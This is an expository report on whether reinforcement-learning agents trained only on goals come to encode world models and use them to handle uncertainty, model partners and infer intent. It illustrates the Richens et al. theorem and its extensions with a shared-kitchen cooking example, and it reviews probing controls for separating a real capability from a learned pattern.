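# How agents trained only to pursue goals can come to handle uncertainty, model other minds and infer intent

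## What is claimed, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains software agents by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a numerical score called the reward records how well it did, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. Although the reward includes no explicit instruction about belief, doubt or other people's aims, some agents trained this way behave as though they were keeping track of what they do not know, what a partner is good at, or what another agent is after. One explanation is that these abilities are byproducts, because an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned how its environment works and can then use that knowledge for other purposes.

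In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, known as a world model. In the discussion after the proof, they write that world models also support social cognition, reasoning about uncertainty and, "with additional structural assumptions", reasoning about intent. They see the theorem as a simple explanation of how abilities associated mainly with human-level intelligence can emerge from goal-directed behaviour. Prominent theories attribute the origin of these abilities in nature to particular pressures, such as uncertain resources or a complicated social life. Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could explain those theories away, because the goals in the proof are either-or navigation tasks and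 the environment contains only one agent.

The argument goes from goals to a world model, and then from a world model to the abilities. A proof with stated assumptions backs the first step. The second rests on the verb "support" and a citation for each ability. For uncertainty, *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lockwood and Si, 2022) surveys helpful techniques for making agents uncertainty-aware. For social cognition, *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that learned to predict how other agents behave. For intent, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a workable formal definition of what it is to intend an outcome. It would be a further finding that an agent acquired a world model because its goals required one and then used that model to handle uncertainty or understand other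 minds, and this could be false even if the theorem is correct.

### The terms, in a shared kitchen

Two agents, a cook and a partner, make soup in a small shared kitchen. The cook is being trained, while the partner's behaviour is fixed. The example follows the experiments in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025), which used a cooking game called Overcooked-AI. In the main set-up, some partners are quick at preparing ingredients and others at serving, and the cook decides which of the two jobs the partner does. The reward depends on how much soup the pair serves.

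The *state* is everything true of the kitchen at a given moment, including where both agents stand, what is in the pot and how fast the partner is at each job. A *policy* is the rule the cook uses to choose actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ given the task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of everything the cook has observed and done so far. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. The reward records that two soups went out, but not that the third was late because the partner chops slowly.

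*Regret* measures how far the cook falls short of the best possible policy on the same task. Richens and colleagues use a close relative, a failure rate $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and require that

$$P(\text{cook reaches the goal}) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\times P(\text{best possible policy reaches it}).$$

If the best policy delivers three soups in time in 80% of attempts and the cook manages 72%, then $\delta$ is 0.1. Regret is measured against the best achievable result, so a cook with a hopeless partner can fail most of the time and still have low regret.

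The cook cannot see how fast its partner is. It can only watch the partner work, and in a larger kitchen perhaps not even that. This condition, in which the current observation leaves out something that matters, is *partial observability*, and the standard way of handling it is a *belief state*. Rodriguez, Parr and Koller define belief states as probability distributions over the underlying states. Suppose half of all partners chop fast and half slowly, and that a fast partner finishes a batch within ten steps 80% of the time, a slow one 20% of the time. Before any work the cook's belief that its partner is fast should be 0.5. After two quick batches (treating them as independent) it should be

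$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^2}{0.5\times 0.8^2+0.5\times 0.2^2}\approx 0.94.$$

A single best guess would lose the difference between 0.5 and 0.94, which affects what the cook should do next. It may be worth giving the partner a trial batch if the probability is 0.5, but at 0.94 the cook can hand over the chopping and get on with something else. Exact belief states take too much computation in large problems, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, though a close approximation is often feasible.

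Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that classical results showed belief states are enough for optimal control but left open whether an agent needs them. The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the whole state. Nayebi proves results for agents that do not, as does Cifuentes (2026) in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

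"World model" is the most troublesome of these terms. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that it still has no universally accepted definition; people apply it to planning modules inside agents and also to video generators that produce realistic footage with no notion of an action. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use it for an internal representation of the current state, and deliberately leave the effects of actions aside. Here it means information sufficient to predict what follows from an action in a given state, whether the agent stores that information explicitly or it is only implicit in the policy. This matches the definition in the theorem, where a world model is any estimate $\hat P$ of the environment's transition probabilities that stays within a known error of the truth:

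$$\left|\hat P(s' \mid s, a) - P(s' \mid s, a)\right| \le \epsilon .$$

A world model, as the term is used here, includes information about how likely the kitchen is to end up in state $s'$ if it is in state $s$ and the cook does $a$. A cook that registers two onions in the pot has a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues. To have one in the sense used here, it also needs the information that a third onion starts the soup cooking.

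To the cook, the partner is part of the environment, so a good enough world model of this kitchen must also include the partner's movements. A *theory of mind* goes further. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one, used the term to mean attributing mental states, such as beliefs and intentions, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because such states cannot be observed directly and because it yields predictions of behaviour. If the cook moves the onions from the left shelf to the right while the partner faces the stove, a cook with a theory of mind would expect the partner to go to the left shelf, because the partner still believes the onions are there. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the two kinds of model separately, distinguishing a "physical" world model of external dynamics from a "mental" one that represents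 an agent's internal states, intentions and preferences.

Inferring intent shows why the further assumptions are needed. For example, the partner might put a plate down in the only doorway and leave the cook stuck. Roughly, on the definition of Ward and colleagues, the partner intended to block the doorway if some other action would have been just as good for it had the doorway been guaranteed to be blocked anyway. A table of what usually happens after a plate goes down is not enough to judge this, because the judgment depends on what the partner wants and what it believes its actions cause.

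### What "trained only to pursue goals" excludes

In this report, a *goal-trained agent* is one whose only training signal is reward or success at goals. This excludes agents trained with labels for what others believe or with an extra objective for modelling others. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) used both. It supervised a belief layer inside each agent with true facts about the environment, and it added to the task reward a bonus for predicting the other agents' beliefs. In the one simple environment tested, the bonus raised the cooperating team's average reward from 2.21 to 2.76 over five training runs. This result is preliminary, but if it holds up, it is mild evidence against the byproduct view, because task reward alone apparently left some useful modelling of others unlearned.

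The definition still allows many design choices. Designers may give the cook a memory, train it with many different partners, or let it assign the jobs, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did. These choices can make knowledge of the partner useful without explicitly requiring it. Researchers may also train a linear probe afterwards, a simple classifier that tries to predict the partner's speed from the cook's internal activity. They train the probe on labels for the partner's speed, which the cook never receives.

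*Machine Theory of Mind* provides a useful contrast because its network, the ToMnet, was trained to predict other agents' behaviour rather than to pursue a goal. Those agents moved around small grid mazes to collect coloured objects. The ToMnet condensed each agent's past episodes into a summary of that agent's character, then combined this with the current episode to predict the agent's next action and which object it would take.

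Rabinowitz and colleagues then gave the ToMnet a version of the Sally-Anne test from child psychology, in which someone leaves an object, the object is moved while they are away, and the child must work out where they will look for it. In the maze, an agent saw its favourite object but had to visit a subgoal first, and when it got there the objects sometimes swapped places. The agent could see only a five-by-five window, so it missed distant swaps, while the ToMnet saw the whole maze. The ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would change course after a swap it could see and keep heading for the old location after one it could not. However, it treated the edge of the agent's vision as less sharp than it was, and so predicted some reaction to distant swaps. Rather surprisingly, its predictions followed the same pattern even when the training episodes contained no swaps.

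This is good evidence that learning to predict competent agents can produce sensitivity to false beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about the cook, which benefits from predicting its partner only to the extent that better predictions lead to more soup. Rabinowitz and colleagues also needed labels to train the ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs explicitly. They obtained these by training the observed agents to report where they believed the objects were, so even those agents had learned from more than reward. They left putting a ToMnet inside an agent that acts among others to future work.

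A language model differs from both the cook and the ToMnet because developers first train it to predict the next word of internet-scale text, as Zhu describes, and only then apply fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, and descriptions of people looking for things where they last left them must be among the most common. If a language model predicts that the partner will try the left shelf, reinforcement learning may have contributed nothing to the answer. Its successes therefore cannot show what reward does on its own.

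### How strong a claim

Suppose the trained cook reliably gives the chopping to partners who chop fast. One could claim that it behaves as if it modelled its partners, that it encodes their speed, or that it uses this information flexibly. People often switch between these claims, although they are very different.

An agent can easily behave as if it had a model of something without having one. A cook with the fixed rule "if the counter has been empty for ten steps, switch the partner to the other job" might allocate work nearly as well as a cook that represents who is fast. Li and colleagues make the same point with a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. Its predictions are perfectly accurate, but calling it a model of the game would be unhelpful. Animal researchers face the same problem. *Chimpanzee minds* sets out the hypothesis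 that a chimpanzee groups bristling hair and pursed lips under "threat display", expects a charge to follow, and gets out of the way. Whether it also thinks of the other animal as angry is a separate question.

*Encoding* means that the information can be recovered. Researchers can look for it in the cook's internal activity, with a probe, or in its policy, by giving the cook many choices and inferring it from what the cook picks. The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns the policy. Neither method shows that the cook uses the information. If the game displayed the partner's speed on the screen, a probe could find it in the cook's network because the network had passed its input along. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem establishes that the policy encodes a world model, but does not establish any specific use of that model, such as planning, or justify deeper claims about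 what the agent knows.

*Flexible use* requires more than encoding. The cook's information about its partner should guide what it does with a partner it has never met, in a kitchen with a different layout, or when a new recipe makes serving the bottleneck. If a researcher alters the network's internal activity so that it registers a slow chopper, the cook should reassign the work. Distinguishing flexible use from a well-learned habit takes tests designed for the purpose. The proof establishes encoding, but not the flexible use that the word "abilities" ordinarily implies.

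## Why an agent that achieves many goals must encode how its environment works

Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the current state in full. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action taken, and it doesn't change over time. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. A kitchen with a single cook would meet these conditions if its equipment never wore out and nothing in it could break for good. Adding a partner whose chopping speed is hidden would violate them, because the agent would no longer see the full state.

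Suppose the hob in this kitchen has an unreliable igniter. When the cook stands at the unlit hob (state $s$) and presses the igniter (action $a$), the flame lights (state $s'$) with probability $P$. $P$ is one entry in the table of transition probabilities that a world model of the kitchen approximates. Could the cook be good at achieving goals without any information about $P$?

### The goals and the bound

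The simplest goals require the agent to reach certain states and take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. These goals can be chained so that the agent must complete them in order, and the number of goals in a chain is its *depth*, written $n$. A *composite goal* consists of several chains, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot should choose the option that is more likely to succeed, so its choice is evidence about which option that is.

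Richens and colleagues then assume a level of competence: the agent's failure rate, as defined earlier, must be at most $\delta$ for every composite goal up to depth $n$. They also assume that the agent always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and history. They assume nothing about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether its preferences are rational. Under these conditions the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

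$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

If an igniter works half the time and a cook has $\delta = 0.1$ for all goals up to depth 51, the bound is $\sqrt{0.5/45}\approx 0.105$, so an estimate extracted from the cook's policy will lie between about 0.40 and 0.60. If the cook is this good up to depth 1,001, the bound shrinks to 0.024. A much worse cook still has to encode the same information if its goals are long enough. With $\delta = 0.9$, which means succeeding only a tenth as often as the best policy, the bound reaches 0.105 at depth 451.

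The bound is less informative for rare events. Suppose that pressing the igniter also trips a fuse one time in a hundred. For $P = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, the bound is about 0.021, twice the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy it. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with any imperfection, or with goals of limited depth, may not need to learn some low-probability transitions. A cook could therefore be very good at its job and have no information about a one-in-a-thousand accident that burns down the kitchen.

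### The proof as a series of bets

The proof describes a procedure for extracting the probabilities from the policy. In effect, an examiner offers the cook a series of bets, each about $N$ presses of the igniter. Before the first press, the cook must bet either that the flame will light at most $k$ times in $N$ tries or that it will light more than $k$ times. Its first action marks its choice, such as picking up a spoon for "at most" or a cloth for "more than". It then presses the igniter $N$ times, turning off the flame if it has lit and returning to the hob after each press. It achieves the goal if its bet is right. The commitment adds one link to the chain and each try adds two (reaching the hob and pressing, then the outcome), so $N$ tries make a goal of depth $2N+1$. The depth of 51 above corresponds to 25 tries.

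Once the cook has chosen, it can only keep pressing. Because every state is reachable and there is no deadline, a competent cook always gets back to the hob eventually, however awkward the kitchen's layout. The number of times the flame lights therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. $P$ is the only feature of the environment that affects the best possible chance of winning on either side.

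For ten tries and $P = 0.7$, the bets in the middle of the series look like this:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most |

An optimal cook switches sides between $k=6$ and $k=7$. The switch marks the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average, $NP$. An examiner who finds the switch can therefore work out $P$ approximately. Nayebi gives a convenient formula:

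$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{N}(1-q_k)-\frac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $q_k$ is the probability that the agent chooses "at most $k$". The optimal cook chooses "more than" on seven bets, from $k=0$ to $k=6$, so the estimate is $(7-0.5)/10 = 0.65$. It misses the true value by 0.05, and more tries would allow a finer estimate.

An imperfect cook may take the wrong side, but only when the bet is close. At $k=6$ the wrong side wins 35% of the time instead of 65%, a failure rate of 46%. A cook with $\delta = 0.1$ cannot make that mistake, or take the wrong side of any of the other ten bets, so its estimate is also 0.65. If $\delta$ were 0.5, the cook could take the wrong side only at $k=6$ or $k=7$. Its first "at most" could come one bet early or one bet late, giving an estimate of 0.55 or 0.75.

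The bets also show why rare events are hard to detect from an agent's choices. If a press trips the fuse one time in a hundred, 25 presses pass without tripping it 78% of the time. An optimal cook would therefore take "at most" on every bet about the fuse, including "at most zero". It would make the same choices if the probability were 0.02 or zero, so we cannot infer from them which of the three probabilities is correct.

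The examiner needs only the first action of each bet, so nobody has to play the bets out. Anyone who can query the policy can write down a table of probabilities, even if the policy itself contains no such table. Richens and colleagues point out that this completes a set of three related problems. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure derives the world model from the policy and the goals.

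I think the bets are indirect questions about $P$. Choosing between "at most six" and "more than six" amounts to judging how reliable the igniter is, so it is hardly surprising that good choices contain that information. I think the theorem is still not trivial, because a truly general agent has to achieve these goals too. But this does affect how far the theorem applies to real agents, since a cook trained only to deliver soup may never face anything like these bets. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof uses only about $n$ of the goals for each transition, and they expect other sets of simple tasks to work as well. Nayebi puts more weight on the limitation, writing that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish internal states "that are never tested by the goals".

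Even a perfect table leaves out some of how the kitchen works. Suppose a pot steams and its lid rattles, always at the same moment. The table can include the probability that both happen after ten minutes on the heat, but that doesn't show whether the steam moves the lid. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in a fixed environment without this causal knowledge. It does need it to adapt when the environment changes, for example when someone fits a heavier lid. The table also doesn't show what would have happened if the cook had acted differently, which matters for judging intent.

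### Agents that look one step ahead

The proof relies on goals with several steps. A *myopic* agent's goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect myopic agent's policy can't be used to narrow down the value of any individual transition probability.

Suppose the hob has two igniters that work equally well. A cook who wants a flame at the next step can always press the left one. This is optimal whether both igniters work 99% of the time or 1% of the time, because the right one is no better. A myopic agent therefore needs to know only which action is best for each target, not how likely it is to work. But even the shortest bet, with one try and a depth of three, distinguishes an igniter that usually works from one that usually fails.

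Nayebi connects the myopic case with the known flaw in the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. It doesn't show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, as people commonly believe. Conant and Ashby treat the policy as a model because it pairs each state with an action. But the action can be the same for every state, so on this interpretation a cook that stands still whatever happens contains a model of the kitchen.

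A constant policy can be good enough for immediate control, as Nayebi notes, but it fails when a task requires several coordinated steps. In the bets, for example, a cook that always chooses "more than $k$" has a failure rate of 1 when $k=10$, since ten tries cannot produce more than ten successes. It therefore does not meet the competence requirement for any $\delta$ below 1.

The theorem also differs from classical results in decision theory, such as Savage's, which show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs and maximised expected utility. Those beliefs need not be accurate. Richens and colleagues observe that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random. Their procedure recovers the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds in the true environment. That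 assumption is stronger in one respect, but competence is much easier to test than rationality.

### The world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposing view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991). As Richens and colleagues describe it, he proposed that the world is its own best model and that all intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action, without explicit representations. A cook built on this principle would press the igniter, look, and press again if the hob was still cold, without predicting whether the flame would light. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the success of model-free agents, which are not given an explicit model of the environment in training, has largely supported this view.

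Brooks's cook is optimal for the ordinary goal of getting the hob lit eventually. It succeeds whether $P$ is 0.9 or 0.1, and an estimate of $P$ would not help it. The bets are different because the cook has to commit before it can observe the result of any press. So the disagreement depends largely on how often an agent's goals require such commitments. An agent loses little by doing without a model when mistakes do little harm and it can try again, but if the first attempt has to succeed, the information must already be in the policy. For this reason, Richens and colleagues suggest that the risk of death could have made world models necessary in nature. They also accept that in domains too complicated to model in advance, agents will have to do some of their learning as they act.

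The theorem still allows for the part of Brooks's claim that concerns explicit representations, since the information may be only implicit in the policy. Richens and colleagues argue that the result removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since a general agent has to learn a model either way. This seems right about how much the agent must learn, but it does not follow that an agent with a built-in model will learn it more easily.

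### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could have up to five outcomes. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. Agents trained on longer walks could handle longer goals.

None of these agents met the theorem's competence requirement. Each failed some goals completely, so $\delta = 1$ and the bound guarantees nothing. The procedure still worked, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell as $n^{-1/2}$, the same rate as in the bound, where $n$ is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate was at most 0.04. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. This suggests that an agent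 can encode a fairly accurate model even if it fails some goals completely, as long as it does well on average.

For any given agent, though, asking about longer goals soon stopped reducing the error much. Among the most experienced agents, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.032 at depth 100, but only to 0.031 at depth 600. The likely reason is that the bets reveal what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers an agent's own model if the agent is competent by that model's standards, even if it is not competent in the real environment.

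The experiment is weak evidence for the byproduct view because the agents already had models. Each built an explicit model of the environment from its random walk and then planned with it. The researchers hid this model from the extraction procedure and recovered a good approximation from the policy. This shows that the procedure works, but not that an agent trained only on reward, with no model built in, acquires one. For such agents, the argument still depends on the theorem and on whether they come close enough to meeting its assumptions.

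### Weaker assumptions

Later work relaxes these assumptions. The original theorem covers only deterministic policies, but many reinforcement learning agents choose their actions partly at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to randomised agents, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because a cook that tosses a coin to choose its side has a one-half chance of winning each bet. The best possible chance is at most 1, so the cook's failure rate is never more than one half, even though its choices contain no information about the igniter.

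Below that limit, randomising weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 25 tries, the bound Cifuentes proves is about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent. He finds this unsurprising, because randomised methods often require less understanding. For example, an efficient randomised test for whether a number is prime uses only elementary facts about arithmetic, while the efficient deterministic test relies on deeper mathematics.

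Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The bets in the original proof are short to describe but very long when written out, since with ten tries each one lists all 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. He uses bets with only two alternatives, such as ten lightings in a row against three failures in a row. Richens and colleagues had used bets of this kind in their experiment. If $P = 0.7$, ten lightings in a row have a probability of 0.028, while two failures in a row have a probability of 0.09 and three have 0.027. An optimal cook therefore prefers two failures to ten lightings, but ten lightings to three failures. Using 2.5, halfway between two and three failures, and solving $P^{10} = (1-P)^{2.5}$ gives an estimate of 0.72.

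With such bets, Cifuentes obtains an error that shrinks in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than $1/\sqrt n$. This is an improvement only for imperfect agents, since the original analysis already gives an error of roughly $1/n$ for optimal ones. The theorem also no longer requires an agent to handle huge composite goals, which matters more for the byproduct view.

Both versions still require competence on every goal in the set. Nayebi asks only for low regret on average across the bets, and he allows randomised policies as well. He starts from an exact relation between regret and mistakes. If the better side of a bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$, and the agent takes the worse side with probability $w$, then its regret is

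$$\delta = w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

At $k=6$ in the igniter example, $m$ is 0.15, so the regret is about $0.46\,w$. With a regret of 0.1 on this bet, the cook could take the wrong side about 22% of the time. Nayebi's formula for $\hat P$ can use these frequencies directly. If the cook chooses correctly only 80% of the time at $k=6$ and perfectly elsewhere, the estimate falls from 0.65 to 0.63.

Close bets tell the examiner little, because taking the wrong side costs the agent almost nothing. Nayebi handles this with a cut-off $\gamma$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$, and uses regret to limit mistakes only on bets where $m$ is at least $\gamma$. For an average regret of $\bar\delta$ over all bets and transitions, the average error is at most

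$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}\ +\ \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}\ +\ O\!\left(\frac1N\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the number of tries grows, but the second does not, and it is always larger than $\bar\delta$. With an average regret of 0.1 and 500 tries, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives a bound of about 0.22 (ignoring the small last term), while the original theorem gives at most 0.024 when $\delta$ is 0.1 on every goal. The bound is looser because regret is limited only on average. An agent with an average regret of 0.1 can take the wrong side on a tenth of the bets, even very lopsided ones, and if those mistakes all go the same way, they shift the estimate by about 0.1. Nayebi's assumption is much more realistic, but the model it guarantees is much less accurate.

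Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether we should expect uniform competence. They consider policies that choose an action from the current state and goal alone, and prove that any such policy that is less than optimal will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if a cook is 1% worse than the best policy at one step, and a goal requires that step 100 times, the cook's chance of success may fall to $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, of the best possible. This does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which requires competence only up to a fixed depth. But the theorem's bound becomes tight only for deep goals, where an imperfect agent is least likely to meet that requirement.

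Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. They use bets whose outcome depends only on that transition, such as exactly $r$ successes against exactly $r+1$. If the agent's choices on these bets are good enough, they certify the transition, and for certified transitions they prove that the error is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-2\delta}\left(\frac{1}{2(n+1)}+\delta P(1-P)\right).$$

This is an advantage when $\delta$ is small and the goals are fairly short. For longer goals it can be worse than the original bound. With $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the second term alone is 0.031, which is more than the entire original bound of 0.024 at depth 1,001. More seriously, certification requires the true transition probability or a good estimate of it, so the method can check what an agent has learned about a familiar environment but cannot extract a model of an unfamiliar one.

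In their experiments, the error on certified transitions fell as the goals became deeper, while the error on the others stayed high. They also built a maze with 625 states, placing a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door along near-optimal routes. When its goal was to write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This agent, like those of Richens and colleagues, planned with an explicit model, so its success where the model was accurate is not too surprising. The maze is still a useful example of an agent that is competent in only some parts of its environment, as most trained agents probably are.

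We can infer much less about what an agent has learned from its behaviour when it performs badly. Lu and colleagues prove that if a policy falls short on a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy looks competent. If a cook keeps losing bets about the igniter, its choices on those bets don't show whether it has accurate information but plans badly, or plans well with the wrong information.

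## How to tell a capability from a learned pattern

A cook that reliably gives the chopping to fast partners may be tracking how fast its partner is. It may also have learned a pattern that gives the same answer in every kitchen it trained in. *Pattern matching* here means success that rests on regularities of the training cases and fails when those regularities change, so good performance in familiar kitchens fits either explanation. Five tests can help, listed roughly from weakest to strongest as evidence that a particular piece of information guides what the agent does:

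1. The agent succeeds with partners or tasks that it never met in training.
2. It still succeeds when surface features change but the underlying situation does not.
3. A linear probe can decode the relevant variable from the agent's internal activity.
4. Changing that variable inside the network changes the agent's behaviour as predicted.
5. The agent uses the same information for a goal that played no part in its training.

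The order is only rough, because a strong result on one test doesn't make up for failure on another. If a probe can decode the partner's speed but the cook fails whenever it meets a new partner, the cook has the information but not much of an ability.

### New partners and altered kitchens

Success with new partners is evidence against the cook having only memorised a routine for each training partner, but the evidence is weaker when the new partners resemble the old ones. If a new partner's speed lies between those of two training partners, the routine for either may work well enough. The cook may also be switching the partner's job whenever the counter stays empty, a rule that works even with complete strangers because it doesn't depend on who the partner is.

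A researcher could expose that rule by leaving a stack of plates on the counter. The partner chops as slowly as before and the best division of labour is the same, but the counter is never empty, so the rule never applies. A cook that tracks its partner's speed should still reassign the work. The researcher could also deliver the onions late, so that the counter stays empty even though the partner is fast. A cook following the rule would then switch when it should wait.

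But researchers can only vary the features they think of, so a cook that passes the plate test might be relying on one they missed, such as how quickly the partner walks. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a cook that has never seen plates on the counter may not recognise the counter, even if it knows a lot about its partner.

### What a probe needs for comparison

A linear probe helps show what information the agent has. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units, then picks the answer with the highest total. The researcher fits the weights on some episodes and tests them on others. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that we can't call a probe's score of, say, 87.8 high or low without something to compare it with.

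Probe results from a trained agent can be compared with results from an untrained network of the same design. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a significant amount of information even from randomised networks. This makes sense for a cooking agent with memory, because a recurrent network with random weights still mixes earlier observations into its current state. A probe will recover some of the partner's history from the untrained network, and only what it recovers beyond that from the trained one can be attributed to training.

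Another control replaces the real labels with random ones, to measure how much the probe can memorise by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that identified parts of speech from the internal activity of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real tags and its accuracy on the random ones *selectivity*. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe, with one hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could learn almost any labels.

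For the cook, the equivalent would be to label each partner "fast" or "slow" at random. If the probe can learn these labels, the network's activity identifies individual partners, and the probe may score well on the real labels by memorising which label goes with each partner. Testing the probe on partners it was not trained on avoids this problem.

The random labels also have to preserve any regularity the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states of a language model will recover the right answer when researchers patch them in. States from early in the model's chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main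 analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For the cook, a similar control would shuffle labels only among games that have been running for the same length of time.

Tests with random labels can still mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other evidence. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe itself. If the network's activity identifies each word, it already contains the information needed to look up that word's random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, accordingly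 treats low selectivity as inconclusive, because the probe may have found the property or exploited something else.

The third control is a probe on the current observation alone, and it matters most for claims about memory. In an invented example, a probe on the cook's memory correctly identifies whether the partner is fast 85% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. But a fast partner usually has a pile of chopped onions beside it, and a probe on the current observation alone is right 80% of the time. Memory therefore adds only 5 of the 35 points above guessing. If a probe on an untrained network's memory were right 83% of the time, training would account for only 2 of those 5 points.

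Subtracting the scores can also understate what memory adds. *Conditional probing* (2021) recommends comparing a probe that receives only the baseline, here the observation, with one that receives both the baseline and the network's activity. Suppose that the observation and the memory in the example each indicate only fast or slow, and that their errors are independent. Combining them doesn't improve accuracy, because the best policy is still to follow the memory, which is right 85% of the time. But the combined probe can estimate its confidence better, because it is right 96% of the time when the two agree and 59% when they don't. Memory therefore adds about 0.26 bits of information to the observation, while subtraction gives only 0.11. The two methods agree if the memory already includes whatever the observation shows, so a researcher should report both.

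These controls don't show whether a model uses the information it encodes. Belinkov describes an experiment in which a property had the same value in every training example, so it was useless for the model's task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's activity. Richens and colleagues add that, because researchers supply the labels, it can be unclear whether a decoded world model is in the agent, the probe, or the two together.

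### From changing the variable to changing the goal

A causal intervention directly tests whether the cook uses its information about the partner's speed. If it does, shifting the cook's internal activity in the direction that the probe associates with "slow" should make it take even a fast partner off the chopping. The cook should also keep doing everything that doesn't depend on the partner's speed, and a shift of the same size in a random direction shouldn't have the same effect. Otherwise the researcher may only have disrupted the network.

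A specific, predicted change in behaviour is strong evidence that this part of the network's activity affects behaviour, but it can still be unclear what the activity represents. Throughout training, a partner that chopped slowly should have been left to serve, so the probe may have found the cook's decision to give it the serving rather than the fact that it chops slowly. To tell which, the researcher needs a situation in which the cook should respond differently to a slow chopper.

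A new goal can help distinguish a capability from a learned pattern. Suppose a guest is running late, so the soup should be ready as late as possible. The slow chopper should now do the chopping. A cook that has only learned to have slow partners serve will get this wrong, while one that has separate information about speed could get it right. Richens and colleagues suggest that an accurate world model could support this kind of generalisation, because in principle an agent can use it to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without more experience.

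A cook trained on a single reward may have no input through which anyone could give it a new goal. One option is to freeze its memory, train only its final layer on the new reward, and compare the result with a cook whose frozen memory was never trained. A better result with the trained memory would show that it holds the information in a convenient form, but not that the cook can use it for the new goal straight away. The new goal also has to differ enough from the old one, since asking for four soups instead of three would prove very little.

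### A worked case: planning in Sokoban

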